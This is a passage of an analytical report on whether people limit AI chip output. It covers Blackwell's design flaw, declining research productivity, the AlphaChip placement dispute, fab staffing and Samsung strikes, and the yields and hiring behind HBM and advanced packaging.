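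Nvidia confirmed the flaw but not the idle lines. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had changed the GPU's mask to improve yield and would begin the production ramp in the fourth quarter of its financial year (The Next Platform (2024)). Huang later said that the chip worked but the flaw had made yields low, which was "100% Nvidia's fault". Nvidia had to write off some of the low-yielding material. The design error reduced the number of working chips per wafer, so designers did affect unit output for a time.

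Blackwell would probably have been scarce even without the flaw. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, called a rumoured redesign of the top wiring layers a primary cause of the delay, but it also reported that TSMC had too little capacity for CoWoS-L, the advanced packaging Blackwell needed. Most of the capacity TSMC had built was for CoWoS-S, an older version, and it was converting some of that. Nvidia's design therefore also limited output by making part of TSMC's existing packaging capacity less useful.

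How much compute such a delay costs depends on what the factory makes in the meantime. Suppose that a new chip gives r times as much computing power as the old one for the same factory capacity, and that it arrives m months late. If the lines stand idle, the loss is m months of the new chip's output. If they make the old chip instead, it is

m × (1 − 1/r)

If a company keeps making its old chip during a three-month delay, and the new chip is 2.5 times as powerful, it loses computing power equal to 1.8 months of the new chip's output. Nvidia was partly able to do this in 2024. Kress expected shipments of Hopper, the previous generation, to increase in the second half of the financial year. Nvidia's revenue more than doubled over that year, so the flaw can't have held back its total output for long.

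A late design would be less likely to leave a fab idle in 2026, because wafers are in short supply and another customer with a finished design would take the capacity if TSMC could offer it in time. The late customer would lose its place, but total output would hardly change.

Nvidia's deal with Groq, a smaller designer of AI chips, suggests how much a working design and the people behind it can be worth. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired some of its employees, for $13 billion at closing and another $4 billion within a year. The price covers both the technology and the staff, so it doesn't show what the designers alone are worth. Nvidia also warned investors that building the technology into its own chips would take significant engineering effort and might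 not work.

### How many researchers a better chip takes

Designers share the task of improving chips with the process engineers and toolmakers who shrink the transistors. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research this takes in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They studied Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is growth of roughly 35 per cent a year. They defined research productivity as

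research productivity = growth rate of transistor density ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, which rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The growth rate of chip density stayed about the same, so research productivity fell to one eighteenth of its earlier level, or by about 7 per cent a year. If the number of researchers had stayed constant and productivity had kept falling at that pace, the growth rate of density would have halved within about ten years.

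The measure may overstate the fall in productivity. Chip companies also spend research money on product features and software that don't increase density, and if that part of their spending has grown, the true fall is smaller. Bloom and his colleagues found large falls with both narrower and broader sets of research spending, but company accounts don't cleanly separate spending on density from the rest. The measure also leaves out other kinds of progress, such as the large gains AI chips have made from simpler number formats and circuits specialised for AI.

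Another objection is that the result depends on how progress is measured. The percentage measure counts going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 as the same amount of progress as going from 50 billion to 100 billion. Someone who counted added transistors instead would conclude that researchers had become vastly more productive. The percentage measure is better for forecasting compute growth, which is itself expressed as a percentage. Finally, researchers may duplicate more of one another's work as their number grows. In that case, part of the fall in productivity comes from crowding and would ease if fewer people worked on the problem.

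These objections weaken the figure of 18 more than they weaken the general finding that steady percentage growth has taken more and more research. For AI chips, the number of skilled people must therefore keep rising to maintain the pace of improvement, unless each person becomes more productive. AI tools could make them more productive, and better chips would in turn speed up AI.

### What AI tools do in design

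Engineers already use AI widely in verification, mostly for separate tasks. In the survey for Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 per cent of the 604 participants used it beyond trials, but only 9.0 per cent said it was broadly integrated into their work. The most common uses were finding the causes of errors, writing tests and measuring how much of the design the tests cover. The benefits participants reported most often were higher productivity and faster debugging. The main obstacles were fitting AI into existing tools, poor data and lack of trust in the results.

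These are opinions, not measured savings in hours, and the survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimisation methods. Suppliers make bolder claims. Semiconductor Engineering's article on the 2024 survey reported that AI assistants had cut some tasks from days to minutes. But a large gain on one task may save little overall. Verification takes about half of project time, so a tool that halved it would shorten a 30-month project to 22 or 23 months. The first wafers would still take months to get through the fab, and so would any respin. First-silicon success fell to its lowest level when AI use was already widespread. Designs also became harder, so this doesn't prove that the tools fail, but it gives no sign that they have removed the need for engineers.

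### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to automate part of the physical layout. It places macros, the large blocks such as memories that engineers would otherwise have to position before software fills in the smaller parts. It places them one at a time and learns by trial and error from a score based on wire length and crowding. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues claimed in *Nature* in 2021 that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who could need months. Google had by then used it for a TPU.

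Outsiders couldn't check this directly, because the TPU designs were secret and Google had not released all the code. In 2023, Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the missing parts and tested the method on public designs. In most of their comparisons it did worse than simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Human experts and a commercial tool generally did better too. The team also found that Google's code used starting positions from a commercial layout tool, which the original paper had not made clear. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher then at Synopsys, raised similar objections and criticised the original paper because data had been withheld.

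Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that the San Diego test was unfair because it skipped pre-training, in which the program learns from earlier designs, and used much less computing power and older types of chip. They also reported that removing the starting positions didn't make their results worse. *Nature* had investigated the complaints and let the paper stand, with an addendum. Google's strongest evidence is its own continued use of the tool. It reported that AlphaChip had laid out 10 blocks of one TPU generation, with wires about 3 per cent shorter than in human experts' layouts, and 25 blocks of a later one, with wires about 6 per cent shorter.

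Neither side's evidence is conclusive. The San Diego team showed that the method has no clear advantage under conditions that others could reproduce, but those conditions left out the pre-training that Google considers essential. Google's figures come from the right kind of chip, but nobody outside the company can check them or try simulated annealing on the same blocks with equal computing power. Google still uses AlphaChip, so the tool is probably useful there, but that doesn't show that it beats the best alternatives. Even by Google's figures, AlphaChip handles one step of the layout and makes wires a few per cent shorter. Shorter wires can make a chip somewhat faster or more efficient, and the tool may save weeks of skilled work, but neither increases the number of wafers a fab can produce.

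## What do people do in a wafer fab, and how does their work limit output?

People in a modern fab keep the machines running, find out why dies fail and adjust the process so that fewer fail. They rarely touch a wafer. Once a fab runs well, this work takes few people. Making the processor wafers for the main AI chips of 2025 took perhaps 2,000 to 5,000 engineers and technicians. Their experience matters more than their number, especially during a ramp, when output depends on how quickly engineers can raise the yield of a new process.

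### What is left for people to do

Wafers travel through the fab in sealed boxes that usually hold 25. Hoists on ceiling rails carry the boxes between machines, and software assigns each box its next destination. The machine opens the box, loads the right recipe (a list of settings such as temperature, gas flow and time) and processes the wafers. Sensors record each run, and software stops the machine if a reading leaves its normal range. Other programs correct small drifts by adjusting the recipe slightly between batches. A box can pass through hundreds of steps without anyone making a decision about it.

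Most of the remaining work concerns the machines and the process. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* describes the main jobs. Process engineers develop the recipes for a step such as etching and keep the step stable. Integration engineers make the steps work together. Yield engineers look for the causes of failed dies, including contamination. Equipment engineers keep the machines reliable, and technicians maintain and repair them.

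Facilities staff supply the machines with clean air, pure water, power, gases and chemicals. Intel's apprenticeship for this job lasts a year and covers mechanical, electrical, vacuum and chemical systems. Toolmakers such as ASML and Applied Materials station field engineers at customers' fabs. These engineers can often recognise a fault because their colleagues have seen it at another fab.

In *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, Karsten and Koslosky (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysed 3,441 American job advertisements for chip manufacturing from January 2023 to April 2025. The advertisements were most often for engineers, followed by technicians and software developers. They were 562 times as likely as American job advertisements overall to mention electronics manufacturing as a skill, and 429 times as likely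 to mention micro manufacturing, which suggests that few people learn these skills in other industries.

The ratios partly reflect the method, because Karsten and Koslosky selected the advertisements by searching for words about chip production. Intel placed the most advertisements in their sample, while TSMC and Samsung placed few, so the sample is a weak guide to the fabs that make most AI chips. Employers most often mentioned general skills, such as problem-solving and communication. These matter in a fab because finding one fault often takes several specialists.

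### One fault, from alarm to repair

In an invented but realistic example, the chamber pressure becomes unstable in a plasma etcher, a machine that uses ionised gas to cut patterns into a wafer. Software stops the machine and puts the latest wafers on hold. A technician checks the log and tests for leaks but finds none. An equipment engineer compares the readings with those of an identical machine and suspects the valve that controls the pressure. If nobody at the fab recognises the pattern, the toolmaker's field engineer takes over.

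The technician then opens the chamber, replaces the valve and pumps the air out again. The machine processes a few test wafers, and a process engineer measures them before letting the machine return to production. Meanwhile, a yield engineer decides whether to continue processing the wafers on hold or scrap them.

The effect on output depends on how long all this takes. The share of time a machine is available is

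availability = running time between faults ÷ (running time between faults + repair time)

Suppose the etcher runs for 200 hours between faults. If a repair takes 10 hours, the machine is available 95 per cent of the time. If the repair takes 30 hours, because the only engineer who knows the fault is busy elsewhere, availability falls to 87 per cent. This drop reduces the whole fab's output by almost 9 per cent if etchers are its scarcest machines, but by little if it has spare etchers.

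Once a fab has enough staff, adding more helps much less. If one of the ten hours is spent waiting for a technician, a larger crew that removed the wait would raise availability only from 95.2 to 95.7 per cent. An engineer who found the cause in one hour instead of four would raise it to 96.6 per cent. Neither a larger crew nor a faster engineer can do much about the time it takes to pump out the chamber and process the test wafers.

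### How many people the world's AI wafers need

McKinsey estimates that a leading-edge fab with a capacity of 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month employs 1,100 to 1,350 engineers and about 950 to 1,200 technicians. If the low ends of these ranges belong together, and the high ends too, the figures work out as follows:

| | Smaller fab | Larger fab |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 20,000 | 45,000 |
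| Engineers | 1,100 | 1,350 |
| Technicians | 950 | 1,200 |
| Wafers per worker per year | 117 | 212 |

The larger fab makes 125 per cent more wafers with 24 per cent more staff. That is 600 extra wafers a year for each of its 500 extra workers, about three to five times the average output per worker. Expanding a fab therefore takes far fewer people per extra wafer than opening another small one, because every fab needs its own specialists for each kind of step.

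Suppose an AI processor die measures 800 square millimetres, nearly a full reticle. About 60 such dies fit on a wafer, and at a yield of 70 per cent, 42 of them work. Each worker then accounts for about 4,900 to 8,900 working dies a year, enough for roughly 2,500 to 4,500 two-die chips before packaging losses.

Epoch AI estimates that the four large American designers used about 400,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025. At 117 to 212 wafers per worker a year, making them would have taken only 1,900 to 3,400 engineers and technicians. Chips from Chinese and smaller American designers would add to this, but the total would probably still be small. Even if the four designers' needs doubled every year until 2028, to 3.2 million wafers, the work would take 15,000 to 27,000 people. Many of them already work in fabs that make phone processors, and when a phone maker gives up wafers to an AI chip designer,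 the same workers and machines make the AI chips.

These figures may leave out some of the fab's own staff. Karsten and Koslosky report that scientists and engineers make up 39 per cent of the American fabrication workforce, while engineers make up about 53 per cent of McKinsey's total. If a leading-edge fab has the same mix as the national workforce, one with 1,100 to 1,350 engineers would have a total staff of 2,800 to 3,500. Making the wafers of 2025 would then have taken about 2,600 to 4,700 people.

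The calculation also excludes everyone outside the fab: field engineers, mask makers, the researchers who developed the process, and the people who make and package memory. It covers a fab in normal operation, while a new fab needs more engineering work per good wafer. And it treats workers as interchangeable, although a fab with 2,000 newly trained workers would produce far less than one with 2,000 experienced ones.

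### Why a new process takes so long to tune

A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps, and each must succeed almost every time. If each of 1,000 steps succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time and any failure ruined a die, only 37 per cent of dies would work. At 99.99 per cent per step, 90 per cent would work.

The steps also affect one another. A film that is slightly too thick changes how long the next etch should last, and heat from a late step can alter layers finished weeks earlier. Simulations can't predict all of these effects, so engineers also have to tune the process on real wafers. They often process half a batch with the old setting and half with the new one, then compare the results. This gradual improvement through trials is called yield learning.

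Engineers get the full result of a trial only when the wafer is finished, which takes months. To save time, they measure wafers along the way, run short sequences of steps on test wafers, and run many trials in parallel. But a short sequence can miss an effect that appears only after later steps, and some trials can't be designed until engineers know the results of earlier ones. If a full trial takes three months, a team can run only four consecutive trials a year.

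Experienced engineers find the cause of a defect faster because they know where to look. Suppose a defect has 20 possible causes and the fab can test five in each three-month round. Testing all 20 takes a year, but an engineer who can rule out 15 from past experience finds the cause in one round. If fixing the defect raises yield from 50 to 60 per cent, a fab with a capacity of 45,000 wafers a month gains as many chips as it would from another 9,000 wafers a month. During a ramp, a few good engineers can therefore add more output than several hundred extra operating staff.

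TSMC tried to speed up this work in 2014 by having engineers develop its 10 nm process in three shifts a day. The extra shifts let engineers read results and start new trials at night, but they don't make a wafer pass through the machines any faster.

### Evidence on tacit knowledge

Nile Hatch and David Mowery, in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), found that the yield of a young process rose with the engineering effort put into it, not just with the number of wafers made. Introducing a new process also slowed improvement in existing ones, because it drew engineers away. If that still holds, TSMC's yields may improve more slowly because it is expanding 2 nm production while opening four more 3 nm fabs by 2028.

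Some of what a firm learns does reach its rivals. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. Costs fell by about 20 per cent each time a firm's cumulative output doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one. Learning carried over only weakly from one generation to the next. These studies are old, and today's fabs collect far more data from their machines, which may have turned some tacit knowledge into records that anyone in the company can search.

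Under a policy called Copy Exactly, Intel builds each new fab to match the one where it developed the process, down to details of the piping. Its engineers can't be sure which details matter, so they copy even those that may not. Staff from the new fab first work at the original one. Copying lets a company open more fabs without solving every problem again, but it doesn't help with the first fab of a new generation.

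The best-known case of know-how moving with a person is Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager who left TSMC in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and in 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung had begun mass production on its 14 nm process, some months ahead of TSMC's comparable 16 nm process, and had won part of Apple's iPhone processor orders.

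In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which had struggled to make 28 nm chips. SMIC began volume production at 14 nm in 2019, and by 2023 it was making a 7 nm phone processor for Huawei without EUV scanners.

Both firms made unusually fast progress after hiring him, but there were other causes too. Samsung was already spending heavily on research, and SMIC had government support and foreign machines. In a resignation letter that became public in 2020 (he ended up staying), Liang credited more than 2,000 engineers with SMIC's progress. TSMC had also accused him of passing on trade secrets, which can include written recipes as well as tacit knowledge. Samsung later fell behind TSMC again, so whatever he brought didn't give it a lasting lead.

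Hiring experienced people doesn't always help. In *Human Capital and Learning as a Source of Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (2004), Nile Hatch and Jeffrey Dyer found that chip plants which hired more people with experience elsewhere in the industry learned more slowly. Training staff and selecting them carefully sped up learning, and plants with high turnover did worse than their rivals. Plants in trouble may hire more outsiders, which could explain part of the slower learning. Another possible explanation is that an ordinary engineer's knowledge is tied to one plant's machines and recipes, while someone in Liang's position knows which approaches to a new process are likely to fail.

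Newcomers to the industry take even longer to become useful. Karsten and Koslosky cite a 2023 American government survey in which companies said engineers without chip experience typically need one to two years of additional training. TSMC's ramps also take one to two years, so an engineer hired when a ramp begins may become fully productive only as it ends. Losing even a few staff can therefore hurt. *끝내 '45조 청구서' 내민 삼성전자 노조* (장 and 곽, 2026) reports that the chairman of Samsung's union claimed more than 200 people had moved to SK Hynix in four months. That is less than 0.2 per cent of Samsung's 128,000 employees, but it could matter if many were experienced HBM engineers.

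### What happened when workers stayed away

Strikes offer a rare chance to see how much a fab produces with fewer people. In June 2024, Samsung's largest union called a one-day strike, the first in the company's history. TrendForce predicted it would not affect memory production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Electronics union to strike for the first time on June 7* (2024). A longer strike began on 8 July. About 6,500 workers took part at first, by the union's count, and they returned in early August without a deal. Samsung said production continued normally, but it had good reason to reassure its customers, and outsiders had no output figures to check the claim against.

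A protest on 23 April 2026 had a much larger effect, if the union's figures are right. About 40,000 workers attended a rally at the Pyeongtaek site, and many then skipped the night shift. CNA's *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* reports that Samsung declined to comment on the figures. 세계일보's *삼성 노조 “결의대회 하루 만에 파운드리 생산 58% 급감”* lists the union's figures for the change in output during that shift. Foundry lines make processors and other chips to customers' designs.

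| Production lines | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Foundry, Giheung S1 | −74.3% |
| Foundry, Hwaseong S3 | −67.8% |
| Foundry, Pyeongtaek S5 | −42.7% |
| All foundry lines | −58.1% |
| Memory, Hwaseong (three lines) | −11.3% to −33.1% |
| Memory, Pyeongtaek (five lines) | −3.2% to −24.6% |
| All memory lines | −18.4% |

세계일보 attributes the difference to foundry lines being less automated than memory lines, and more dependent on skilled staff, because a foundry makes many different products. That is plausible, but foundry workers also had more reason to join the protest. In March, Samsung had offered memory workers bonuses worth 607 per cent of their annual salary and foundry workers far less, according to Tech Times' *Samsung's 50,000-Worker Walkout Begins May 21* (2026). Higher absence on the foundry lines could therefore explain part of the gap in output.

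The loss was small, because an 18.4 per cent drop over eight hours equals about an hour and a half of normal memory production, and the fab may have recovered some of it later. The union also had an interest in making the drop look large. But if the figures are even roughly right, automated lines can't run at full output for even one night when they are short of staff.

This doesn't show that labour was the bottleneck before the protest. A 28-minute power cut at a Samsung factory in 2018 destroyed 3.5 per cent of that month's world output of flash memory, according to Tom's Hardware, but that doesn't mean more electricity would have raised Samsung's normal output.

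The union then planned an 18-day strike from 21 May. Tech Times, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, reported that from 14 May Samsung started fewer new wafers and put lithography and etching machines on standby, because stopping a line abruptly would ruin the wafers on it. So the threat alone probably reduced output. Kim Dong-won of KB Securities estimated that, in the worst case, automated lines would need another two to three weeks after the strike to return to normal. If production had stopped completely during both the strike and the recovery, Samsung would have lost 9 to 11 per cent of a year's output.

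A complete stop was unlikely, because a South Korean court had ordered the union to keep safety work and work that prevents product damage at normal levels. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) also mentions media reports that some customers might refuse chips made during the strike because nobody could guarantee their quality. Even if the machines had kept running, Samsung might not have been able to sell everything they made. Business Standard's *Samsung reaches tentative labour union deal, averting crippling strike* reports that the two sides reached a tentative deal on 20 May and the union suspended the strike.

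A dispute at Micron in Taiwan that autumn was even less of a test. More than 2,000 workers at its Taoyuan plant had planned to strike on 22 October, but only a handful did (The Straits Times, *Handful of Micron workers strike in Taiwan*). The union conceded defeat in November (AFP, *Taiwan union ends bonus talks with Micron after 'defeat'*).

The dispute may have affected future output more than current output. UA.News' *Micron nearly halts Taiwan plant construction over labor dispute* cites a Taipei Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Micron had almost stopped building a new plant in Taoyuan because it was worried about its agreements with the unions. The plant was due to start making HBM and other memory in 2028. Micron did not comment on the plant but said its existing operations were continuing as usual.

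## How much do memory stacking, packaging and testing depend on people?

Machines now do nearly all the physical work of stacking memory, packaging chips and testing them. These stages still employ more people per dollar of investment than a wafer fab. Their engineers can also raise output a lot by reducing faults, because one fault can ruin a package full of good parts. But TSMC nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity in each of three years, so staff shortages can't have slowed packaging much.

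### From hand assembly to fab-like lines

For decades, packaging mainly protected a die and connected it to a circuit board, as NDTV explains. In the 1960s, workers did this largely by hand, using a microscope and fine wire to join each contact on the die to a metal lead. Dies are light and cheap to fly, so American companies sent them to places with low wages. Fairchild, one of the first chipmakers, opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in the early 1960s, and others went to Malaysia and the Philippines.

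Machines later took over the wiring, but much of the industry stayed where its skilled workers were. Taiwan's ASE, now the largest packaging and testing company, hired specialists from the Philippines when it was building up its factories nearly 30 years ago, according to a promotional DIGITIMES article, *IDA Partners with Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry to Advance Global Talent Strategy*. ASE still employs nearly 6,000 people in Malaysia.

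Advanced packaging depends less on cheap labour and more on fab technology. The shared base in CoWoS is an interposer, a piece of silicon with wiring but no transistors. *AI Expansion* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) explains that chip manufacturers usually do this packaging themselves because they can make the interposer. ASE and Amkor have to buy it from a company with a fab.

### How memory makers build a stack

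An HBM4 stack, the newest kind, has 12 memory dies on top of a base die. Stacks of 16 were still in qualification in 2026, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

While the dies are still on the memory wafer, machines etch thousands of vertical holes into each one, fill the holes with copper to carry power and signals through the stack, and add tiny solder bumps. A grinder then thins the wafer to about 50 micrometres, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. Analysts cited by TrendForce estimate that 16-layer stacks need dies about 30 micrometres thick. At that thickness silicon bends and breaks easily.

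A saw cuts the wafer into dies, and a bonder stacks them with placement accurate to a few micrometres or better. Samsung and Micron put a film between the dies, then press and heat each layer in turn. SK Hynix melts the solder in all the layers at once and fills the gaps with liquid resin. SK Hynix says this method copes better with dies that bend but carries heat away less well. Testers check every finished stack before it goes to packaging.

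Technicians keep these machines running, as in a fab, while engineers have the harder job of finding settings that work. When SK hynix moved to 12 layers, its dies became 40 per cent thinner and the gaps between them 13 per cent narrower, and its usual process no longer worked well. The company says its engineers solved this by changing how they thinned the wafers and adding a brief burst of intense heat during stacking.

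HBM output also depends on a few specialists at the toolmakers. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that Hanmi, which then made nearly all the bonders for HBM, withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's fabs in April 2025 after SK Hynix ordered machines from a rival. It estimates that without them SK Hynix would have had to stop shipping its main products within months, or even weeks. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned. Hanmi's leverage came from its near-monopoly on the machines as well as its engineers' skills, but SK Hynix evidently could not quickly replace those engineers with its own staff.

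### How the package comes together

Patel, Xie and Wong describe the machines' part in CoWoS-S, the older version of the process. Technicians and engineers typically do the rest.

| Step | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Making the interposer | Etch and plate vertical connections and wiring on a silicon wafer | Tune the process, as in a fab |
| Placing the dies | Set processor dies and HBM stacks on the interposer; an oven melts the solder | Set up the machine for each product; investigate misplaced dies |
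| Filling and moulding | Put resin under and around the dies, bake it and polish it flat | Adjust the resin and temperature to prevent bending and air pockets |
| Thinning and cutting | Grind the interposer to about 100 micrometres, add solder bumps, cut the wafer into units | Replace worn wheels and blades; look for the cause of cracks |
| Attaching the substrate | Solder each unit to the substrate, the board beneath it | Match the settings to each supplier's substrates |
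| Final test | Run each package and sort good from bad | Write test programs; trace failures to a cause |

Blackwell's CoWoS-L packaging replaces the single silicon interposer with small silicon bridges set in resin. One package can contain more than ten bridges, so there are more parts to place and more ways for it to fail.

### Why faults multiply

Suppose that a package has n parts, that each survives assembly with probability p, and that one failure ruins the whole package. The share of good packages is then

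package yield = pⁿ

*YAP+* (2025), a study of bonding yields, calculates the yield of a package without spare dies by multiplying the yields of its parts. If each of 12 parts has a 99 per cent chance of being good, about 89 per cent of packages will be good (0.99¹² = 0.886). The same calculation applies to a stack of 12 memory dies.

Now suppose an engineer finds the cause of half the failures, so that p rises to 99.5 per cent. Out of 1,000 packages, the number of good ones rises from 990 to 995 if each package has one die, and from 886 to 942 if each has twelve parts. The discovery therefore raises output by about 0.5 per cent in the first case and 6 per cent in the second.

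Bad parts that pass their tests also lower package yield, and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) includes them in its yield estimate. If 70 of every 100 dies work and the test catches 99 per cent of the bad ones, 0.4 per cent of the dies that pass are still bad. If each package contains ten dies that passed this test, about 4 per cent of packages will fail even with perfect assembly. Engineers who write better tests can therefore raise output without changing the packaging line.

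Real packages don't follow the formula exactly. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model, multiplies the yields of successive stages for ordinary single-die chips but warns that this is too simple for packages with several dies. Patel and colleagues point out that a slight tilt that is harmless in one layer of a memory stack can add up to a failure higher up. Designers can also include spare connections, which make some faults harmless. Spares are needed because the base of one HBM4 stack has 16,148 bumps. If one bump in a million failed and there were no spares, 12 per cent of packages with eight stacks would be lost.

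The room for improvement also differs a lot between products. TSMC's current CoWoS packages have yields above 98 per cent, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026), so engineers could add only 1 or 2 per cent to output by raising yields further. Intel's rival EMIB-T was reportedly at about 90 per cent. Samsung's HBM4 yield rose from below 60 per cent when mass production began in February 2026 to 80 per cent by August, according to Korean press reports cited in TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026). If so, Samsung's engineers raised output by at least a third in six months without needing new machines.

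The problem returns with each new generation. TSMC (2026) plans a package for 2028 with about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. If about one part in 500 fails, a ten-part package has a yield of 98 per cent, but a 30-part package would have a yield of 94 per cent. To get back to 98 per cent, engineers would have to cut failures to one in 1,500. They also have less time to do this, because TSMC has shortened the development of each CoWoS generation from about two years to one. Shortages are making chip companies buy materials from several suppliers, whose products bend and expand differently. This makes the process harder to control, according to Jun He, who runs advanced packaging at TSMC.

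### How many people the new plants need

Companies often announce a new plant's cost along with the number of jobs it will create. Taipei Times (2020) reported such figures for an ASE campus in Kaohsiung. Figures for plans made in 2026 appear in UDN's *日月光砸1,237億元擴產 科技業缺工燒向產線基層、職缺年增35%*, Focus Taiwan's *SPIL breaks ground on advanced IC packaging, testing plant in Yunlin* (2026) and Evertiq's *ASE breaks ground on new Renwu facility to expand testing cluster* (2026).

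| Project | Investment (NT$ billion) | New jobs | Investment per job (NT$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE, Kaohsiung campus, 2020 | 94 | 8,600 | 11 |
| ASE, packaging and testing in Kaohsiung and Tainan, 2026 | 123.7 | 3,553 | 35 |
| SPIL, CoWoS plant in Yunlin, 2026 | 100 | 2,200 | 45 |
| ASE, Renwu test site, 2026 | 108.3 | over 1,000 | up to 108 |

The newer projects need a third to a tenth as many people for the same investment, partly because their machines are more expensive and partly because of automation. The Renwu site, for example, will use driverless vehicles to move chips and software to inspect them. The differences are approximate because the job counts are promises and UDN's figure leaves out foreign workers.

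When Amkor broke ground in Arizona, it said its $7 billion campus would create up to 3,000 jobs, or one per $2.3 million. SPIL's plant cost $1.4 million per job, and Renwu up to $3.4 million. By comparison, a leading-edge fab that costs $20 billion and has 3,500 staff works out at $5.7 million per job.

The research firm Yole expects companies to invest nearly $28 billion in advanced packaging in 2026, according to NDTV. If that money creates jobs at the same rate as the two middle projects in the table, the new plants will need roughly 20,000 to 26,000 people. That is a lot for one city but not for an industry spread across Asia, since ASE alone had 25,000 people in Kaohsiung in 2020.

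ASE's chief executive, Tien Wu, said the company had to hire at least 3,000 people in 2026 and another 1,000 in 2027, UDN reported. SemiMedia describes them as engineers. TSMC planned to hire about 8,000 people in Taiwan in 2026, including production technicians with only a high school education, but that figure covers its fabs as well as its packaging plants. UDN also reports that one large chip company was offering technicians an average of more than NT$800,000 a year (about $25,000) plus bonuses.

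SPIL's head of administration said its biggest challenge was finding people and getting them used to the production line quickly. SPIL has therefore given a university in central Taiwan a small packaging line where students can practise running and repairing machines. The line includes a wire bonder, so some of the training is in older packaging.

### Half a million dollars each

Pay at the HBM makers has risen far more. SK Hynix expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won in 2026 and had agreed to put a tenth of it into bonuses, according to *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages* (Nam, 2026). That comes to roughly 700 million won (about $500,000) for each of its approximately 35,000 employees. The average bonus for Samsung's 78,000 chip workers was about $340,000, roughly three times the company's average pay in 2025, according to *Samsung averts strike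 with $340,000 bonuses for semiconductor workers* (Jacobs).

These bonuses are weak evidence that workers are the bottleneck. They are a fixed share of profit, so they rise whenever memory prices rise, even if the company has all the staff it wants. SK Hynix's August wage deal offered a rise of only 6.3 per cent in ordinary pay, according to CNA's *South Korea's SK Hynix union approves tentative wage deal with management*. Workers rejected it over how much of the bonus would be in shares, then accepted a revised version in September.

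Competition for staff plays some part. SK Hynix removed its limit on bonuses in 2025, and Samsung followed after employees began leaving for its rival. Samsung's largest union, which was asking for higher pay at the time, said that foreign companies were "luring our engineers with exceptional offers" (Liu and Seo, 2026, *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*). Moves between Samsung and SK Hynix don't change the total number of HBM engineers, but they could slow the company that loses engineers.

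### How fast capacity grew once the money came

In July 2023, when TSMC was already rushing orders to toolmakers, Patel, Xie and Wong expected the packaging shortage to last until mid-2024. It lasted until early 2025, but TSMC had more than doubled its packaging capacity by the end of 2024. If labour had been the main limit, extra money would have bought little extra capacity at first.

By August 2026 TSMC had nearly doubled its CoWoS capacity every year for three years and was running ten advanced packaging plants, according to He. If its packaging staff had grown at the same pace, nearly half would have had less than a year's experience at the end of each year. Yet yields on packages in volume production were above 98 per cent. So TSMC either needed few extra people for each extra wafer or could train newcomers quickly.

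TSMC may also have moved experienced engineers from its fabs to packaging. If so, packaging grew easily partly because the fabs lost staff to it, and specialists such as ASE, which have no leading-edge fabs to draw on, would find it harder to grow the same way.

New plants can open quickly too. ASE broke ground at Renwu in April 2026 and planned to start the first phase a year later. Since newcomers to the industry need a year or more of training, ASE would have to hire them before the building is ready or take experienced people from other firms. Hiring late could therefore delay a plant like Renwu, but is less likely to delay SPIL's plant in Yunlin, which will open in 2028.

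When packaging became tight again in 2026, managers still didn't name staff as the cause. One said in August that TSMC was "getting very close" to meeting demand, and identified memory and ABF substrates (the boards under the packages) as the industry's bottlenecks. In April, ASE added $1.5 billion to its investment plans, $900 million for buildings and infrastructure and $600 million for machines, according to CNA's *Taiwan's ASE expects strong demand to boost advanced chip packaging sales*.

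HBM supply is expected to grow more slowly than TSMC's advanced packaging capacity. TrendForce expects HBM shipments, measured in memory capacity, to rise by 50 to 60 per cent in 2027, while TSMC forecasts that its packaging capacity will grow by more than 80 per cent a year through 2027, according to The Tribune. HBM production and advanced packaging both need people who can bond thin dies and find faults, so a general shortage of those skills would not explain the difference. HBM also needs memory wafers and the machines that make the vertical connections. In 2025, Patel, Xie and Bennett identified those machines as the main bottleneck in converting ordinary memory lines to HBM.

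## How far do construction crews and toolmakers limit new factories?

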